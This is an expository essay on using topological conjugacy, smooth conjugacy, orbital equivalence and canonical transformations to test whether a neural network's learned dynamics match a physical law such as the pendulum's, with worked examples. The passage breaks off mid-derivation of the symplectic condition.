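# Canonical transformations and topological conjugacy as tests of whether a network has learned a physical law

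## States, laws and coordinates

Topological conjugacy, from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and canonical transformation, from Hamiltonian mechanics, are exact ways of stating that two descriptions of a motion describe the same system. Physicists use such changes of description to replace awkward variables with convenient ones. They are also useful for testing whether a neural network has learned a physical law. A network trained to predict how a pendulum swings or how a planet orbits forms its own internal variables, and nothing in the training forces them to be angles, positions or momenta. The test must therefore compare two rules written in different variables, often without a known way to translate between them.

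### The pendulum as a dynamical system

An ideal pendulum is a weight on a rigid rod that swings without friction in a vertical plane. Its angle and momentum together determine its future motion. The angle alone is not enough, because the weight could be swinging in either direction. A *state* is a set of data complete enough to determine a system's future, and the *state space* is the set of all states the system can be in. The pendulum's state space has two dimensions, the angle q (measured from the hanging position) and the momentum p. It is shaped like a cylinder because q = π and q = −π are the same upright position.

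In units where the mass, the length of the rod and the strength of gravity all equal one, the law of the pendulum is

q̇ = p,  ṗ = −sin q,

where the dot means a rate of change in time. These two equations attach an arrow to every state, pointing where the state is about to go and as long as the motion is fast. This field of arrows is the *vector field*. Following the arrows for a time t carries each state to a later one, and the rule that does so, written fᵗ, is the *flow*. Mainieri, Cvitanović and Spiegel, in *Go with the flow*, a textbook chapter on dynamics, require three things of a flow: no motion happens in zero time, moving for a time s and then for a time t comes to the same as moving for s + t, and the result varies continuously with the starting state and the time. The requirement about adding times means that the law is the same at every moment and that the state holds everything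 the law needs. It also follows that two different trajectories can never cross, because a state at the crossing would have two futures.

Cameras and simulations record at intervals. If the interval is Δt, the flow reduces to one map F, which takes a state to the state Δt later. Applying F repeatedly produces the sampled motion. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* that any step-ahead predictor, whether a numerical solver or a neural network, implicitly approximates this map.

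The pendulum has two *fixed points*, states that never change. The weight hangs at rest in the stable one and balances upright in the unstable one. The ordinary back-and-forth swings around the hanging state are *periodic orbits*, trajectories that return to their starting state after a finite time. If the momentum is large enough, the weight goes over the top and keeps going round, which also makes a closed loop on the cylinder. A single energy separates swinging from spinning. At that energy the weight slows as it climbs towards the upright position and, as *Strong Trajectorial Ontological Differentiation* (2026) describes, reaches it only after infinite time.

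An *attractor* is a set of states onto which the flow contracts a whole surrounding region. *Streams and Graphs of Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that the phase portrait of the frictionless pendulum, the drawing of all its trajectories, has no attractor. Adding a little friction, so that ṗ = −sin q − cp with c small and positive, turns the closed loops around the hanging state into spirals that wind down into it, which makes the hanging state an attractor. With c = 0.001, the two pendulums would give nearly the same forecast over a few seconds, but their phase portraits differ in kind. A network can therefore have a very small short-term prediction error and still produce the wrong kind of phase portrait.

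### Hamilton's equations

Both equations of the frictionless pendulum come out of a single function,

H(q, p) = p²/2 − cos q,

the kinetic energy plus the potential energy. *Hamilton's equations* are the recipe for getting the motion from it:

q̇ = ∂H/∂p,  ṗ = −∂H/∂q.

Here ∂H/∂p is p and ∂H/∂q is sin q, which recovers the pendulum's law. A *Hamiltonian* is any function H that generates a motion in this way. A system with n positions has n momenta and 2n such equations, and its state space is called phase space.

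The lecture notes *Hamiltonian mechanics and phase space* build H from the Lagrangian L, which for the pendulum is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Each momentum is the derivative of L with respect to the matching velocity, pᵢ = ∂L/∂q̇ᵢ, and H is the sum of the products pᵢq̇ᵢ minus L. H equals the total energy as long as the definition of the coordinates does not depend on time. Otherwise a Hamiltonian need not be the energy, so a learned function that generates the right motion may not be the energy either.

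If H does not depend explicitly on time, it keeps its value along every trajectory. The chain rule gives

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)q̇ + (∂H/∂p)ṗ,

and putting in Hamilton's equations turns the right-hand side into (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. So the pendulum stays on the curve of constant H where it started. Values between −1 and 1 are swings, values above 1 are full rotations, and H = 1 is the borderline case. This also explains the missing attractor: a swinging pendulum cannot settle into the hanging state, where H = −1, without losing some H on the way.

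For small swings, sin q is close to q, so the pendulum is approximately a *linear oscillator*, q̇ = p and ṗ = −q, with H = (q² + p²)/2. The oscillator's trajectories are circles that all take the same time, 2π, to complete, whereas the real pendulum takes longer the wider it swings.

Hamilton's equations pair each position with its own momentum, with a minus sign in one of the two equations. An arbitrary change of variables can break this form. Canonical transformations are the changes of variables that preserve it for every Hamiltonian.

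### What counts as a network's internal dynamics

Comparing a network's law with the pendulum's requires a law inside the network, meaning an internal vector and a fixed rule that advances it in time. Some architectures provide both directly.

A recurrent network keeps a state vector s and updates it at every step from its previous value and the new input x. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the update as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). If we hold the input constant, or feed the network its own predictions as input, the next state depends only on the current one. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly treats the update rule of a recurrent network as a dynamical system with memory.

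In a latent world model, an encoder E turns observations into a *latent state* z, and a transition rule F advances z by one step. After the first encoding, F can run on its own output for any number of steps without new observations. The encoder usually needs several video frames because a single frame does not show velocity. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a method for training such models, uses three. In the ideal outcome the paper describes, the latent state is an invertible change of coordinates of the physical state, and a latent trajectory that starts at the point corresponding to a physical state continues to match that state, under the same change of coordinates, as it evolves.

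Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turn this ideal into a definition. A latent world model is *faithful* if encoding and then predicting gives the same latent state as letting the physical system evolve and then encoding, and if two different physical states never share a latent state. The second condition excludes an encoder that sends every observation to the same point, paired with a rule that leaves the point where it is. Such a model predicts its own latent states perfectly but contains no physics. They tested three existing designs (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm, and found that none of them solved its task by faithful modelling. An investigator can therefore compare a latent rule with the law of the environment, but an agent's good performance does not show that the two resemble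 each other.

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, are harder to fit into this picture. A transformer passes a series of past observations up through a stack of layers to produce the next observation. Mozer and colleagues argue that because activity flows only upwards, each updated state has to sit in a deeper layer than the state it came from, so the number of layers limits how many times the state can be updated. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that each layer has its own weights. The update rule therefore changes from layer to layer, so the passage through the layers can't stand in for a law of motion. Duthé and colleagues add that a transformer keeps no internal representation explicitly matched to the physical state, and instead works on a state that it implicitly rebuilds from past observations each time.

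A transformer may not need the law in step-by-step form to predict motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer with a long context predicts planetary motion by fitting an ellipse to all the previous points and continuing the curve. This can give good forecasts, but it uses no rule for getting from the present state to the next. When the experimenters limited the context to the most recent positions, the transformer instead computed gravitational forces and stepped the motion forward.

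One can still define a rule for a transformer by repeatedly predicting the next item, appending it to the window and dropping the oldest item. *Chaos in reason* treats a language model this way, as a discrete map on the whole window of hidden states. This makes the state space much larger. A window of twenty pendulum angles is a point in twenty dimensions, but the windows that a real pendulum can produce fill only a two-dimensional surface. Elsewhere the map is still well defined but corresponds to no pendulum, so comparing it with the pendulum requires finding that surface first.

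### One law in many coordinates

Suppose now that a network does have an encoder E and a latent rule F, and that they fit the data exactly. For every observation x, with x′ the observation one step later,

E(x′) = F(E(x)).

Pick any invertible map h on the latent states. Build a new network whose encoder is h∘E (encode with E, then apply h) and whose rule is h∘F∘h⁻¹ (undo h, take a step with F, apply h again). Starting from the new encoding of x, the new rule gives

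h(F(h⁻¹(h(E(x))))) = h(F(E(x))) = h(E(x′)),

which is the new encoding of x′. The new network fits exactly as well as the old one. Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, a paper on learning latent states whose rule has a short formula, states this as a proposition for every bijection h, and adds that the formula for the new rule may be far more complicated than the formula for F, or far simpler.

The proposition assumes an exact fit, which real networks do not achieve. This hardly matters if the network has a decoder D that turns latent states into predicted pictures, because replacing D with D∘h⁻¹ makes the two networks output the same pictures, including any errors. But if error is measured only by distance in the latent space, h changes the error. For example, doubling every latent coordinate quadruples the squared error without changing anything of substance. Huang therefore treats comparisons of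 latent error between separately trained models as descriptive only.

The linear oscillator shows how much a change of coordinates can hide. A quarter of a period takes the state (q, p) to (p, −q); call this map F. For h take multiplication by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that the new coordinates are

u = q + p,  v = p.

The matrix is invertible, with q = u − v and p = v. In the new coordinates, the quarter-period map h∘F∘h⁻¹ takes (u, v) to (2v − u, v − u). We can check this on the state (q, p) = (1, 0), where the weight is displaced and at rest. The oscillator takes this state to (0, −1), which translates to (u, v) = (−1, −1). Translating first gives (u, v) = (1, 0), which the new map also takes to (−1, −1).

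In continuous time the disguise is better still. The equations q̇ = p and ṗ = −q become

u̇ = −u + 2v,  v̇ = −u + v.

These equations still describe the same frictionless oscillator. The quantity q² + p², which becomes u² − 2uv + 2v² in the new coordinates, is constant along every trajectory. A physicist who found the equations in a network and read them term by term might mistake −u for friction and +v for a source of energy, and conclude that the network had learned a damped, driven system.

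If h is linear, ordinary regression from (u, v) to (q, p) recovers the matrix. Researchers routinely do this with *probes*, small models fitted to predict known physical quantities from a network's internal vectors. But h may be nonlinear, and a probe tests only states, while a law describes how states change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated both problems on the cart and pole. In one model, they used the true physical state as the latent state and added noise to the transition rule. The probes still recovered the state perfectly while the predictions deteriorated. In another model, they passed the state through an invertible nonlinear map. The linear probe did badly even when the dynamics had no noise and the only fault was the choice of variables.

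Outside such staged cases it is hard to tell which of the two one is looking at. Huang trained networks on noisy 32-dimensional observations of a simulated pendulum, with a latent space of two dimensions. Formulas fitted afterwards to the latent states of an ordinary predictor came out long; in one run the equation for the first coordinate alone had eight terms. When the training also rewarded short formulas, the same run gave

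ż₁ = −0.806z₂,  ż₂ = 0.822z₁ + 0.177 − 0.143z₁²,

which looks rather like an oscillator. Meanwhile the share of variation in the true state that an affine map (a matrix plus a shift) could recover from the latent state fell from 0.814 to 0.293, averaged over three runs. That drop could mean that the short law is the pendulum's law in curved coordinates, or that it is a different law. The affine score cannot decide between them. The equations themselves offer a better clue. Near its resting point the short law oscillates with an angular frequency of about 0.84, where the pendulum's small swings have frequency 1, and no differentiable change of coordinates with a differentiable inverse can alter that number. At least in that run, the learned law is an approximation to the pendulum and not a translation of it.

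In practice, training partly constrains h. Schmidt and colleagues measured how well an affine map could take the latent states of one training run to those of another, averaging over three control tasks. DreamerV3 scored 43.4 percent and LeWM 99.5 percent, so some methods produce nearly the same coordinates every time. Consistent coordinates do not show that the learned law is correct, however. LeWM's latent predictions one second ahead scored zero in the same comparison, so the rule it learned was useless at that range.

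A fair comparison between a known law G on physical states and a latent rule F must therefore search for a map h from physical states to latent ones that satisfies h∘G = F∘h, the relation that defines conjugacy. The result depends heavily on which maps are allowed. A search limited to affine maps would reject a correct law in curved coordinates. Arbitrary bijections may scatter neighbouring states across the latent space, so a match found with one could be very weak evidence that the network has learned the law. Continuous maps, differentiable maps and canonical transformations lie between these extremes. It remains to decide which of them should count as translations between two descriptions of one law, and what the existence of such a map implies about the law the network has learned.

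## Conjugacy and its weaker and stronger forms

The conditions on the translation h specify how smooth it must be and whether the two systems must have the same timing. Each set of conditions preserves some physical facts and loses others.

### Topological conjugacy

Let f advance the states of one system by a step, and let g do the same for another system. The two are *conjugate* if an invertible map h, from the states of f to the states of g, satisfies

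h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. If h and its inverse are also continuous, h is a *homeomorphism*. It may stretch and bend the state space but may not tear it or glue parts of it together, and the systems are then *topologically conjugate*. For flows the relation has to hold at every time: h(fᵗ(x)) = gᵗ(h(x)).

A conjugacy h automatically preserves some physical facts. If x* is a fixed point of f, then g(h(x*)) = h(f(x*)) = h(x*), so h(x*) is a fixed point of g, and the fixed points correspond one to one. Applying h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) n times gives h(fⁿ(x)) = gⁿ(h(x)), so a state that returns after n steps corresponds to one that also returns after n steps. In continuous time, the periods agree exactly. Stability is preserved because h is continuous, so states that converge to a fixed point correspond to states that converge to its partner. In *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings*, Bramburger,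 Brunton and Kutz (2021) look for the periodic orbits of a simple learned map and use h⁻¹ to carry them back to the more complicated original system.

Rates of decay do not survive. Take two quantities that die away to zero,

ẋ = −x,  ẏ = −100y.

The variables x and y could be the excess temperatures of two cups of tea, with y decaying a hundred times faster than x. The map h(x) = sign(x)|x|¹⁰⁰ is continuous and so is its inverse. In a time t, x shrinks by the factor e⁻ᵗ, so h(x) shrinks by e⁻¹⁰⁰ᵗ, just as y does. The two laws are therefore topologically conjugate. In the time x takes to halve, y falls by a factor of about 10³⁰, and h accounts for this difference by compressing the region around zero (it sends 0.5 to about 8 × 10⁻³¹). Jongeneel (2025), in *A generalized global Hartman-Grobman theorem for asymptotically stable semiflows*, gives the general form of h, with exponent b/a for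 decay rates a and b, and notes that a linear h works only if the rates are equal.

Topological conjugacy can also change the shape of the approach to equilibrium. In polar coordinates, ṙ = −r and θ̇ = 1 give a spiral into the centre, while ṙ = −r and θ̇ = 0 give a straight path to it. The map that keeps r and replaces θ by θ + ln r turns the spiral into the straight path, because over a time t, θ rises by t and ln r falls by t, so the new angle stays constant. The map twists the plane infinitely often near the centre but is still continuous there, because every angle gives the same point at r = 0. So a weight that swings back and forth as it settles can be topologically conjugate to one that returns to rest without swinging.

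### Smooth conjugacy

Both tricks rely on violence at a single point. *Smooth conjugacy* rules them out by requiring h and its inverse to be differentiable. Glendinning and Simpson (2023), in *Differentiable conjugacies for one-dimensional maps*, show what this adds. Differentiating h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) at a fixed point x*, with y* = h(x*), gives

h′(x*) f′(x*) = g′(y*) h′(x*).

The inverse is differentiable, so h′(x*) is not zero and cancels, leaving f′(x*) = g′(y*). This slope is the factor by which one step multiplies a small displacement from the fixed point.

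For flows with several variables, the same argument applies to the matrices of partial derivatives of the two vector fields. If A and B are these matrices at corresponding fixed points, and M is the matrix of derivatives of h, then B = MAM⁻¹, so A and B have the same eigenvalues. The real parts of the eigenvalues are rates of growth or decay, and the imaginary parts are angular frequencies. No smooth change of variables could therefore turn the frequency of 0.84 in Huang's learned law into the pendulum's frequency of 1. Nor could one turn the law for one cup of tea into the law for the other, since their eigenvalues are −1 and −100.

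Smoothness can fail in a much less obvious way. The *logistic map* takes x to 4x(1 − x). The *tent map* takes y to 2y if y is at most ½ and to 2(1 − y) otherwise. Both are chaotic on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning that they drive neighbouring states apart until long forecasts become useless. The translation between them is

x = sin²(πy/2),

with inverse y = (2/π) arcsin √x, as Carney, González-Tokman and colleagues (2025) write in *An Improved Autoencoder Conjugacy Network to Learn Chaotic Maps*. To check it, put x into the logistic map. The result is 4 sin²(πy/2) cos²(πy/2), which equals sin²(πy). Applying the tent map to y first and then translating also gives sin²(πy), on both halves of the tent.

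Yet at the fixed point 0 the logistic map has slope 4 and the tent map has slope 2. Near zero, x is roughly (πy/2)², so doubling y quadruples x. The translation is flat at both ends of the interval and its inverse is infinitely steep there, so the maps are topologically but not smoothly conjugate. (Skufca and Bollt, whose work comes up below, call this translation a diffeomorphism, which is true only away from the ends.)

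The failure occurs only at the edge. At the other fixed point, x = ¾ and y = ⅔, both slopes are −2. Cycles of p steps are compared by their *multiplier*, the product of the slopes along the cycle. Glendinning and Simpson show that its size is 2ᵖ for every cycle of the logistic map except the fixed point at 0. Multipliers in the tent map have the same size, since its slope is ±2 everywhere. A test for smooth conjugacy would thus reject the pair because of one fixed point, although the multipliers match for infinitely many other cycles.

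Chaotic maps generally have infinitely many cycles, and a smooth conjugacy has to match the multiplier of every one. Few pairs of maps that arise in practice do so, but some do. Glendinning and Simpson prove that the maps

x → 4x(1 − x)(1 − ℓx) / (1 − ℓx²)²,  0 ≤ ℓ < 1,

are all smoothly conjugate to one another. Setting ℓ = 0 gives the logistic map. A network that had learned the formula with ℓ = 0.5 would have learned the logistic map in other coordinates, though nobody would guess it from the formula.

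### Orbital equivalence and semiconjugacy

Another way to loosen conjugacy is to let the clocks differ. Write f(t, x) for the state that a flow reaches from x after a time t, and g(t, y) likewise. Berger and Wynne (2018), in *On the classification of finite-dimensional linear flows*, define *orbital equivalence* by

h(f(t, x)) = g(τ(t, x), h(x)),

where h is a homeomorphism and τ increases with t. The map h carries each trajectory onto a trajectory and keeps its direction, but the partner may run faster in one place and slower in another.

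In the smooth version, the derivatives of h carry the arrows of one vector field to arrows that point the same way as those of the other. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, write this as

M(x) v(x) = c(x) w(h(x)),

where v and w are the vector fields, M(x) is the matrix of derivatives of h, and c(x) is a positive speed factor. If c equals 1 everywhere, the systems are smoothly conjugate.

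Orbital equivalence preserves fixed points, cycles and their stability, but not necessarily periods. The swings of a frictionless pendulum and the motions of a linear oscillator are orbitally equivalent because both form nested loops around a resting state. They are not conjugate, because only the pendulum's period depends on the width of the swing. A smooth equivalence also preserves the ratios between the eigenvalues at a fixed point, since c multiplies them all by the same number. For a damped oscillator near rest, this means that the fraction of amplitude lost in each cycle is preserved.

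Berger and Wynne call the relation *flow equivalence* when τ is a positive constant times t. This changes only the unit of time, which seems fair to allow for a network trained on numbered video frames without the time between them. Letting the speed factor vary from state to state is a much larger concession, because the test then no longer checks when things happen.

*Semiconjugacy* still matches each step of f to one step of g, but h may lose information by sending several states of f to the same state of g. The equation is again h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), and h must be continuous and *onto*, meaning that it reaches every state of g. Carney and colleagues mention the *doubling map*, which takes θ to 2θ and drops the whole-number part. Setting x = sin²(πθ) reduces it to the logistic map. Here h sends θ and 1 − θ to the same x. The doubling map takes ⅓ to ⅔ and ⅔ back to ⅓, but h sends both to x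 = ¾, so a two-step cycle of the doubling map becomes a fixed point of the logistic map.

The direction of h matters when one of the systems is a network. If h takes physical states onto latent ones, the network may reproduce only part of the physics, such as one of two independent pendulums. If h takes latent states onto physical ones, the latent rule contains the whole physical law and possibly other variables. Every system has a semiconjugacy onto a single motionless point, so a semiconjugacy means little until one knows which states h merges.

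| Relation | Condition on h | Fixed points and cycles | Periods | Rates of decay and growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth conjugacy | Commutes with the motion; h and h⁻¹ differentiable | Same number and stability; spirals stay spirals | Same | Same |
| Topological conjugacy | Commutes with the motion; h and h⁻¹ continuous | Same number and stability; spirals may straighten | Same | May differ |
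| Orbital equivalence | Carries trajectories to trajectories in the same direction | Same number and stability | May differ | May differ; the smooth version keeps ratios at fixed points |
| Semiconjugacy | Commutes with the motion; h continuous and onto | Several may merge | May shorten | May differ |

Smooth conjugacy implies topological conjugacy, which implies both orbital equivalence and semiconjugacy. Smooth orbital equivalence neither implies topological conjugacy nor follows from it. It holds between the pendulum's swings and the linear oscillator, which are not topologically conjugate, but not between the spiral and the straight fall, which are topologically conjugate.

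### A small amount of damping

Orbital equivalence is so permissive that one might expect any good model to pass. Compare the undamped oscillator with a slightly damped one,

q̇ = p,  ṗ = −q − 2γp,  γ = 0.0001.

The damped amplitude shrinks as e^(−γt). After ten cycles, or about 63 units of time, the amplitude is about 0.6% smaller than without damping. It takes about 1,100 cycles to halve.

The two laws are nevertheless not orbitally equivalent. Every trajectory of the undamped oscillator except the resting state is a closed loop. A homeomorphism maps closed loops to closed loops, and the damped oscillator has none. This holds however small the damping is, even for γ = 10⁻¹².

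There is no semiconjugacy between the damped and undamped systems either. Every damped trajectory approaches the resting state, so a continuous h that commutes with the motion would have to send it to an undamped trajectory that also approaches a fixed point. The only such trajectory is the resting state itself, so h would send everything there and would not be onto. In the other direction, h would have to send each loop to a loop or a fixed point. The damped system has no loops and no fixed point except the resting state, so h would again send everything there.

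If γ increases from 0.0001 to 100, the oscillator no longer oscillates and instead returns slowly to rest. Berger and Wynne show that linear flows in the plane fall into exactly eight topological classes, and that all the flows in which every motion decays to zero belong to a single class. The systems with γ = 0.0001 and γ = 100 are therefore topologically equivalent.

Under the loose notions, then, two oscillators whose damping differs by a factor of a million are equivalent, but an undamped oscillator and a very slightly damped one are not. Smooth conjugacy distinguishes the two damped oscillators, but it also distinguishes γ = 0.0001 from γ = 0.000101. Since no trained network gets every rate exactly right, an exact smooth test would reject practically all of them. To test whether a network has learned the law of a pendulum, an investigator can choose a notion that treats very different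 laws of friction as equivalent or one that rejects near-perfect copies. For a frictionless pendulum, even the loosest notion that keeps h invertible rejects near-perfect copies.

### Linearization and structural stability

The merging comes from the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which dates from around 1960. The *linearization* of a vector field at a fixed point is the linear system with the same matrix of partial derivatives there. The fixed point is *hyperbolic* if no eigenvalue of that matrix has real part zero, so that small displacements in every direction either grow or decay exponentially. The theorem states that near a hyperbolic fixed point, a continuously differentiable vector field is topologically conjugate to its linearization.

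The pendulum's upright state is hyperbolic even without friction. Its eigenvalues are then 1, for falling away from the top, and −1, for the special approach that ends balanced there. The hanging state is hyperbolic only with friction. Without friction, its eigenvalues are i and −i, and the theorem does not apply. The theorem's conclusion can fail when the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. For example, if friction is proportional to the cube of the speed, the linearization at the hanging state is a frictionless oscillator, but the actual motion dies away.

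The linearization still contains rates, but topological conjugacy does not preserve them. Kuiper and Ladis independently classified linear flows in 1973. According to *Topological Conjugacy of Non-hyperbolic Linear Flows* (2017), their result is that two linear flows are topologically equivalent exactly when they have equal numbers of expanding directions, equal numbers of contracting directions, and linearly conjugate motion in the directions that neither expand nor contract. A hyperbolic fixed point has no directions of the last kind, so the numbers of expanding and contracting directions determine the nearby motion up to a continuous change of coordinates.

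The merging extends much further for fixed points that attract everything nearby. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global Linearization Without Hyperbolicity*, prove that such a system is topologically conjugate to ẏ = −y on the fixed point's whole *basin*, the set of all states that converge to it. The theorem does not require hyperbolicity, but it does require the motion to have a unique continuation from every state through all past and future time.

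Their construction surrounds the fixed point with a closed surface that every trajectory in the basin crosses exactly once on its way in. Each state is labelled by where its trajectory crosses the surface and by the time left until the crossing, which is negative if the crossing has already happened. The conjugacy deforms the surface into a sphere and places each state in the direction of its crossing point, at a distance from the centre equal to e raised to the time left. Letting the system run for time t reduces the time left by t, so the distance shrinks by the factor e⁻ᵗ, just as it does under ẏ = −y.

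The construction works equally well for a pendulum in air and a pendulum in honey. A network trained on a damped pendulum could get the friction, gravity and dependence on angle wrong and still be topologically conjugate to the true law throughout the basin, provided it had one attracting state in the right number of dimensions.

Jongeneel extends the result to systems that stop completely in a finite time. For example, the speed v of a block sliding with dry friction falls at a constant rate, v̇ = −1 in suitable units, until the block stops. A block in a viscous fluid slows exponentially and never quite stops. Setting y = eᵛ turns v̇ = −1 into ẏ = −y, so the two laws coincide for as long as the first block slides. The match fails only when v reaches zero, because y is then 1 and under the viscous law y would keep shrinking. Jongeneel proves that such a match always exists for systems of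 this kind outside any neighbourhood of the resting state, however small, but only for a limited time. Up to a change of coordinates, the matched systems are "practically indistinguishable", and Jongeneel expects this to matter for learning stable systems from data.

A conjugacy test can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting near-perfect copies. Whether it does depends on *structural stability*, an idea Andronov and Pontryagin introduced in the 1930s. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every system close enough to it is topologically conjugate to it (*On the Stability of the Set of Hyperbolic Closed Orbits*, 2009). Two systems are close if the derivatives of their laws are close as well as the values. For flows, mathematicians usually require only orbital equivalence, since a slight change in the law nearly always changes the period of a cycle. Hyperbolicity makes a system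 robust in this sense. For maps, *Homotopy shadowing* (2008) states the principle that two hyperbolic maps are topologically conjugate if they are close enough.

If the true law is structurally stable, any network that approximates it closely enough is equivalent to it, so finding h adds little evidence beyond the small error itself. If the law is not structurally stable, no accuracy short of perfection guarantees a match, and a match may fail because of an error too small to matter in any experiment.

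Conservative systems mostly belong to the unstable group. At a fixed point of a Hamiltonian system, the eigenvalues come in pairs λ and −λ, so there is a growing direction for every decaying one. A stable fixed point has no growing directions and therefore no decaying ones, so all its eigenvalues have real part zero. It is therefore never hyperbolic, and even the slightest friction changes its type.

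A network that is conservative by design cannot introduce friction. This is enough to preserve orbital equivalence for a single pendulum, because the orbits remain closed loops even if the learned strength of gravity is slightly wrong. With more degrees of freedom, orbital equivalence can fail even without friction. For example, if two uncoupled frictionless oscillators have frequencies 1 and √2 and both are moving, their joint state never returns to where it started, because the ratio of the frequencies is irrational. If the second frequency is 1.4142 instead, the system still conserves energy and stays close to the original for a very long time, but every trajectory closes up after 5,000 cycles of the slower oscillator, so the two systems are not orbitally equivalent.

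*Hyperbolicity and Stability for Hamiltonian flows* (2012) proves that, in phase spaces of four or more dimensions, a Hamiltonian system on a given energy surface can be structurally stable only if it is *Anosov*. In an Anosov system the whole energy surface is uniformly hyperbolic, which means that around every trajectory some displacements grow exponentially and others shrink exponentially, with none in between except along the direction of motion. Such systems exist, and the 2009 paper on closed orbits shows that in four dimensions they persist under small changes in the Hamiltonian. But a system with stable, regular oscillations, as in the usual textbook examples of mechanics, is not Anosov.

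These distinctions are hard to test on real measurements. Dłotko, Lipiński and Signerska-Rynkowska (2023), in *Testing topological conjugacy of time series*, call conjugacy "very fragile" because an infinitesimal change in a parameter can destroy it. For example, two rotations of a circle are conjugate only if they turn by the same angle, possibly in opposite directions. Finite recordings made just before and just after such a change are nearly the same, so a test on data won't detect the loss of conjugacy until the parameter has moved much further. Dłotko and colleagues conclude that their tests can give evidence against a proposed h but can never prove that it is a conjugacy. The difficulty remains even when the formula of the learned map is known. According to *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025), earlier work proved that no computation can guarantee in general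 that a learned map is conjugate to the true one.

### Mostly conjugate systems

One option is to measure how far two systems are from being conjugate, instead of judging them only "same" or "different". Skufca and Bollt (2007), in *Relaxing conjugacy to fit modeling in dynamical systems*, argue that conjugacy is too strict a test for models, because a model simplifies its target and so is almost never conjugate to it. They also reject the usual alternative, the average squared difference between the two maps.

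One example is a map whose graph looks like a noisy drawing of 3.83x(1 − x), with a slope of 10 or −10 wherever the slope is defined. Good least-squares smoothing recovers the clean parabola, which fits the graph closely but has the wrong long-run behaviour. The parabola has a stable three-step cycle that attracts other states, whereas the noisy map has no stable cycle and its states wander over a whole interval.

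Skufca and Bollt keep the equation h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) and drop the demand that h be a homeomorphism. Any function that satisfies the equation they call a *commuter*. In *A concept of homeomorphic defect for defining mostly conjugate dynamical systems* (2008), they find commuters by repeated substitution. Let g be a lopsided tent map with its peak of height b at position a, and let f be a symmetric tent map of height ν. On the left half of the interval the equation becomes

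(b/a) h(x) = h(2νx),

which gives h(x) = (a/b) h(2νx). A similar formula holds on the right half. Start with any guess for h, put it into the right-hand sides, and take the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most a/b or (1 − a)/b, whichever is larger. Both are below 1 for the maps they consider, so the guesses converge to a single function. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.9, the function is a true conjugacy for one height ν between 0.72 and 0.73. At other heights it has jumps, and if f is too tall it is also no longer one-to-one, because f then has motions that g cannot reproduce.

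The *homeomorphic defect* measures how badly a commuter falls short of being a homeomorphism. It is a weighted average of four quantities:

- the fraction of the target space that h misses;
- the amount of both spaces involved where h sends several states to one;
- the largest jump in h;
- the largest jump in its inverse, which appears as a flat stretch in the graph of h.

The modeller chooses the weights and may restrict the comparison to the states that matter. In their worked examples, Skufca and Bollt weight the four terms equally and use substitutes that are easier to compute. Two nearly conjugate tent maps then have a defect of 0.016. A logistic-like map with an extra hump has a defect of about 0.074 against a tent map of nearly the same height, but only about 0.009 against a much shorter tent map, even though the shorter map's graph is further from its own. On the states where each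 map eventually stays, the shorter tent map folds the interval in much the same way as the humped map.

The defect can also determine parameters that a standard invariant cannot. Skufca and Bollt used it to fit a simple map to successive peaks in the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection. Their candidate maps had two adjustable numbers, a slope m and an offset t. The *entropy* of each candidate, which measures how fast the number of distinguishable motions grows, is ln m whatever t is, so matching entropy cannot determine t. The commuter does change with t, so minimising its defect gives a way to choose t.

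However, two maps can have a small defect and still behave very differently. Skufca and Bollt compared the logistic map 3.84x(1 − x) with a chosen tent map and obtained a defect of about 0.006. Almost every starting state of that logistic map ends up in a stable three-step cycle, while the tent map is chaotic and has no stable cycle. The commuter collapses whole intervals of logistic states to single points, but the simplified measure records only the length of the longest interval, not their total length. Skufca and Bollt acknowledge that even a defect of zero need not mean that h is a homeomorphism. Their examples are all one-dimensional maps, and outside special families they had no proof that the substitution converges.

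The defect does not help with the oscillators. Let h be a commuter from the undamped flow to the damped one, not necessarily continuous. The undamped oscillator returns to x after a time 2π, so the damped oscillator must return to h(x) after the same time, which it does only if h(x) is the resting state. Every commuter in this direction therefore sends the whole plane to one point, whether γ is 100 or 10⁻¹². Relaxing the conditions on h cannot change this, because the problem comes from requiring the equation to hold exactly.

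The alternative is to keep h invertible and let the equation hold only approximately, which raises the separate problem of how the errors grow as the motion continues. Chen and colleagues do this for orbital equivalence. They map one vector field through h and average the cosine of the angle between its vectors and those of the other field, so perfect alignment scores 1. If h leaves every state unchanged, the vectors of the undamped oscillator and the one with γ = 0.0001 differ in direction by at most about 0.0002 radians, and the score is below 1 by at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. An investigator could not tell from this score alone that one law conserves energy and the other does not.

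## Canonical transformations and the structure they preserve

Canonical transformations preserve the pairing of positions and momenta in Hamilton's equations, whereas conjugacy treats momenta like any other coordinates. Requiring a canonical transformation between a learned law and a known one is a stricter test than requiring a smooth conjugacy, but it can reject a correct law because of the variables the network uses.

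### The symplectic condition

Collect the positions and momenta of a system into one column x = (q₁, …, qₙ, p₁, …, pₙ). Hamilton's equations then become

ẋ = Ω∇H,

where ∇H is the column of partial derivatives of H. The matrix Ω has the block rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with 1 standing for the n × n identity matrix. It contains the pairing and the minus sign, and H contains everything particular to the system.

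Now replace x by new variables z = h(x). Let M be the Jacobian of h, the matrix of its partial derivatives, and let K be the same energy written in the new variables, so that K(z) = H(x). By the chain rule, ż = Mẋ and ∇H = Mᵀ∇K, so

ż = MΩMᵀ∇K.

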